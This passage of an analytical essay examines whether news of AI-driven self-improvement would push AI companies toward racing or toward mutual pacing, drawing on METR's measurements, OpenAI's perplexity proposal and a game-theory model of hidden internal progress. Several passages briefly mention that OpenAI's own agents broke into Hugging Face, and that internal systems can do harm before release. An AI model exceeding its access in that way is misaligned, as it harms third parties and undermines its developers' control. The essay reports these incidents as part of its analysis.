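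Some agreements may withstand such news better than a pause does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model with a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. Losing then matters less, so companies have less reason to cut safety. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner gives away half its prize, and companies consider the donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The pledge then lowers effective enmity to 0.625. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 68 percent. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge after learning one another's capabilities.

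*The IAEA Solution* (2022) examines a different bargain, in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the two countries can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them. Capability news could therefore destroy such a bargain or make one possible, depending on how it changes their estimate of the gap.

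On this reasoning, adoption news is the most likely to make a company shorten its own safety tests, and capability news is the most likely to end a mutual pause. Google's response to ChatGPT is some evidence for the first claim. The second rests on theoretical models and inference, because the leading AI companies have not yet had a mutual pause that a surprise could end.

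## What a self-improvement signal would look like

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and help train new models. A self-improvement signal is news that this work by AI systems is speeding up the development of later models. In the extreme case, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, a system would design and build its successor without human help. Rivals could also react to news of a much smaller speedup.

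News of self-improvement would at first resemble a cost surprise. Suppose a laboratory's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a capability index, and AI agents then double that pace with the same staff and chips. When rivals first hear of this, the laboratory has no better model yet, only a cheaper way to make one, because each point now takes half the time. Three months later, its best model is 3.75 points above trend, which rivals could attribute to luck. After a year it is 15 points above trend, which is a capability surprise.

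Rivals could copy DeepSeek's efficient training methods and then count on the savings. But agents that speed up research may also help build better agents, so rivals would have to guess how much faster research will become. Adoption data would help little, because a company can use its agents internally for months while its downloads and subscriptions remain in line with expectations.

### Three routes to rivals

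Rivals could hear about a speed-up from the developer, pick it up from a leak or rumour, or infer it from the developer's releases.

Developers choose what to disclose, and they may want to look fast if they are about to sell shares or slow if they fear regulation. Anthropic had both reasons in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing to go public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

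A rumour can be enough to start a response. In September, one led OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work on mathematics. Other people could read OpenAI's proof, but a rumour about the pace of research would give them nothing comparable to check. It would also be easy to misread. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Suppose a rival hears only the number and gives a 10 percent chance that all of Anthropic is moving 12 times as fast, and that its pace is otherwise normal. The rival's estimate of Anthropic's expected pace rises to $1 + 0.1 \times (12-1) = 2.1$ times normal.

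A rival could infer from a lab's model releases that AI is speeding up the lab's research, without needing an informant, but the inference would be slow and ambiguous. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI was causing an acceleration, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have built it with an unusually large increase in computing that it couldn't sustain. More progress per unit of computing would be better evidence than quick releases, but to measure that, a rival would need to know how much computing went into each model.

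Outsiders also learn little from releases if a company keeps its best models internal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration became clear only with scores from unreleased models.

### What the companies measured

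Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September. The index rates the company's research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at level 4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

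Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

The index also measures who does the work and not how fast it goes. If agents did 26 percent of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only

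$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Help with the other 74 percent would raise this figure, and time spent checking the agents would lower it.

OpenAI announced in early September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also gives the next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human researcher, but they needed human intervention in more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Each researcher was running more experiments than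 ever, though OpenAI had also given them more computing power.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* updated these figures on 18 November. Between March and October, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

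Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. People still supplied most of the ideas. The pre-training researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

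OpenAI's researchers value the agents so much that the median respondent in a survey would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power for three months to keep them. The agents' effect on the models is much less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, says that OpenAI's frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Even if the two calculations are comparable, OpenAI's models improved only 17 percent faster.

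People tend to overrate how much AI helps them. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated their gains.

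METR has also tested agents on a small version of the real task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models continue from a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1 and 1.5 percent. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the results underwhelming but noted that newer models might do better.

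### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data. In a 5 November report quoted by Mowshowitz, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was less precise, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

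METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the causes are additive, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 gained over the old pace, and Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times that pace without it.

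Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz recalls that about six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

This finding is compatible with the speedrun's results. The agents in that test worked alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR also used older models in the speedrun than the ones covered by its newest data from Anthropic.

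The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times during the study. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

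Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is one developer's forecast of how its rivals would use a detailed self-improvement signal, and it serves Anthropic's commercial interests, as he admits.

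### A training curve as a shared limit

OpenAI disclosed something more sensitive on 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of how well the company's models have learned to predict text in pre-training. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

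$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower score means better predictions. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability these models gave to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent.

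Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific goal. He expects further powerful capabilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements to pre-training as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

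A limit on perplexity would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done. It would also count gains from more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But it would miss progress made after pre-training. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in those years, so a perplexity limit would have missed one of the largest advances of the period. Pachocki concedes this weakness, and adds that companies use different data and that nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity.

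The curve bends steeply in 2026, which a rival might take as proof that AI was improving itself. Pachocki attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, but a rival cannot check that explanation. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, gave the first known response from a competitor. He supported the proposal and published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on the same data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Microsoft's models trailed OpenAI's newest ones, and Microsoft was one of OpenAI's main investors, so this is a weak test of how a leading rival would respond. No company had accepted a limit when Pachocki made the proposal.

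### Calls for pacing, and what followed

In July, before these figures appeared, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that companies were close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on tools that would make it possible to control the pace of this research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they didn't ask for a pause.

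The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and several other senior researchers, but they disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". OpenAI did act with restraint, but this followed the break-in at Hugging Face by its own agents, and it used the time to strengthen security and monitoring. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

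On 6 September, days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns. OpenAI announced its research intern at almost the same time. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. The heads of rival laboratories endorsed it, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor to Astra, a decision also based on evidence about how a particular model behaved. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

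Releases continued through the autumn. Anthropic had published the card for Haiku 5.5 by early November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, 76 days after GPT-6 Astra. By Thanksgiving, users in a weekly roundup by Mowshowitz were comparing Google's new Gemini Neon with Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

Neither the releases nor METR's estimate proves that the executives didn't mean what they had said. A company can release a finished model while slowing work on the next one. The doubled pace that METR estimated is an average over a year, and only the last seven weeks of its study came after Amodei's essay. Two of the three new unreleased models that METR identified finished training in August–September and September–October, so Anthropic may have planned both runs before he wrote the essay. But nobody has published evidence that either company's research slowed after September, apart from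 the pauses that followed specific incidents or test results.

There is some evidence of more safety work. The time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing in one week in July. It considered this figure conservative but gave no earlier week for comparison. By the definition of racing used here, a company that speeds up research and also expands safety work isn't clearly racing, though its capabilities may still advance faster than its safeguards.

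### How long a company can hide its progress

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how much secrecy is compatible with pacing. They use a version of their model in which each company keeps a system internal for a fixed deployment lag, $L$. The system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the lag ends.

Suppose both companies have been pacing and one secretly switches to top speed. Its faster work reaches the market after a time $L$, and the rival notices and starts racing too. But the rival's products keep improving at the slower pace for another $L$, because they came from work it did before it noticed. The cheating company gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ and keeps it as long as both race.

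With the same values as before ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ and $r=3$), the cheating company's profit grows at a rate of 1.5 while the rival's products are still on the slower path, and at a rate of 1 afterwards. Counting from the moment when its faster work reaches the market, and per unit of profit at that moment, cheating is worth

$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(1.5+\lambda)s}\,ds + e^{0.5L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(2+\lambda)s}\,ds.$$

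The first integral covers the period before the rival's response reaches the market. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor $e^{0.5L}$ is the extra profit from the lead. Working out the integrals gives

$$B(L)=\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}\left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right).$$

Continuing to pace is still worth 0.4. Pacing can therefore last only if $B(L)$ is no more than 0.4, and the longest lag that allows this is

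$$L^*=\frac{-\ln\left[0.8(1-\lambda)(2+\lambda)\right]}{1.5+\lambda}.$$

At a hazard of 0.6, the expression in square brackets is $0.8\times0.4\times2.6=0.832$. Its logarithm is about −0.184, so $L^*\approx0.184/2.1\approx0.088$. At a hazard of 0.8, the expression is 0.448, and $L^*\approx0.803/2.3\approx0.349$.

The table gives these results in months, again treating one unit of model time as ten years. The last column extends the formula to a top speed of 1.1, as if AI had made development 10 percent faster.

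| Hazard | Longest lag, $L^*$ | In months | In months, if top speed is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.088 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.197 | 24 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.349 | 42 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 0.609 | 73 | 32 |

Pacing fails at any disclosure lag when the hazard is below 0.5, and can survive any lag when the hazard is 1.0 or above. Between those values, a higher hazard makes cheating less attractive, so pacing can survive a longer lag. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

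The last column matters most for self-improvement. A speed-up of only 10 percent cuts the longest tolerable lag by more than half in every row, because a cheating company can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. A disclosure rule that was strict enough before AI started speeding up research might therefore be too loose afterward.

Real lags can last for months. One of the unreleased Anthropic models that METR identified finished training in July and was still internal in early November. That lag is shorter than most of the limits in the table, but the comparison means little because the hazard and the unit of time are both invented.

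The model also leaves out two things internal systems can do. They can help build their successors, so a real company could gain a larger hidden lead than $(1-g)L$. They can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by committing to reveal its internal progress, for example by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Anthropic has promised to admit such evaluators. McCandlish says METR's autumn study was separate from that promise, but he uses it to illustrate why evaluators are useful.

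### Would rivals race or hold back?

The first reason to expect a race is that a higher top speed makes permanent pacing harder, even if safety work speeds up equally. If AI doubled both the top speed and the speed of safety work in the example without a lag, the first cutoff would rise from 0.5 to 1.0, above the hazard of 0.6. The companies would gain twice as much capability in each year of racing while facing the same danger per year.

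Delay also sets a company back further when everyone is moving faster. At 15 points a year, a company that stops for two months of testing falls 2.5 points behind where it would have been, and at 30 points a year it falls 5 points behind. If a rival's agents are helping to build better agents, managers may also fear that they will never catch up.

A rival could also respond almost immediately, because it already has coding agents and can assign more of them to research. Choi's point about a competitor's success applies here, since a company that doubted whether AI could speed up research would learn, even from a heavily redacted report, that someone had done it.

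News of self-improvement could encourage restraint because the people closest to the work find it alarming. Adoption news carries no such warning, but OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely, and the July letter came from employees of the companies that would profit from automated research. Pacing could continue if the news persuaded companies that the danger had risen along with the speed. If top speed doubled and safety work stayed the same, the hazard would have to rise from 0.6 to at least 1.5 for pacing to continue.

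The signal might also surprise developers less than outsiders. Mowshowitz was struck that many people, including METR's team, had not expected so much acceleration, but OpenAI's researchers could already see their agents taking over more work each month. A company that hears its rival is getting the same help from its agents doesn't necessarily learn that it has fallen behind. If the news arrives while it is still a cost surprise, companies have some time to agree on limits before much more capable systems exist.

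On balance, I expect the news to favour racing if a company hears only that a rival is moving faster. The percentage of work that is automated does not show how the systems behave, and the pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and failed safety tests. Restraint seems more likely when several companies publish comparable figures and an outsider can check them. The evidence for this distinction is thin. OpenAI responded to an unverified rumour about mathematics by rushing its own effort, and Microsoft responded to OpenAI's published training curve with a matching disclosure, but neither episode involved a leading rival discovering that it had been left behind.

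Outside checks are hard to arrange because the evidence that would best convince a rival may also help it go faster. An evaluator could see all the evidence and publish only the pace of progress, roughly as METR did. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's number enough to hold back.
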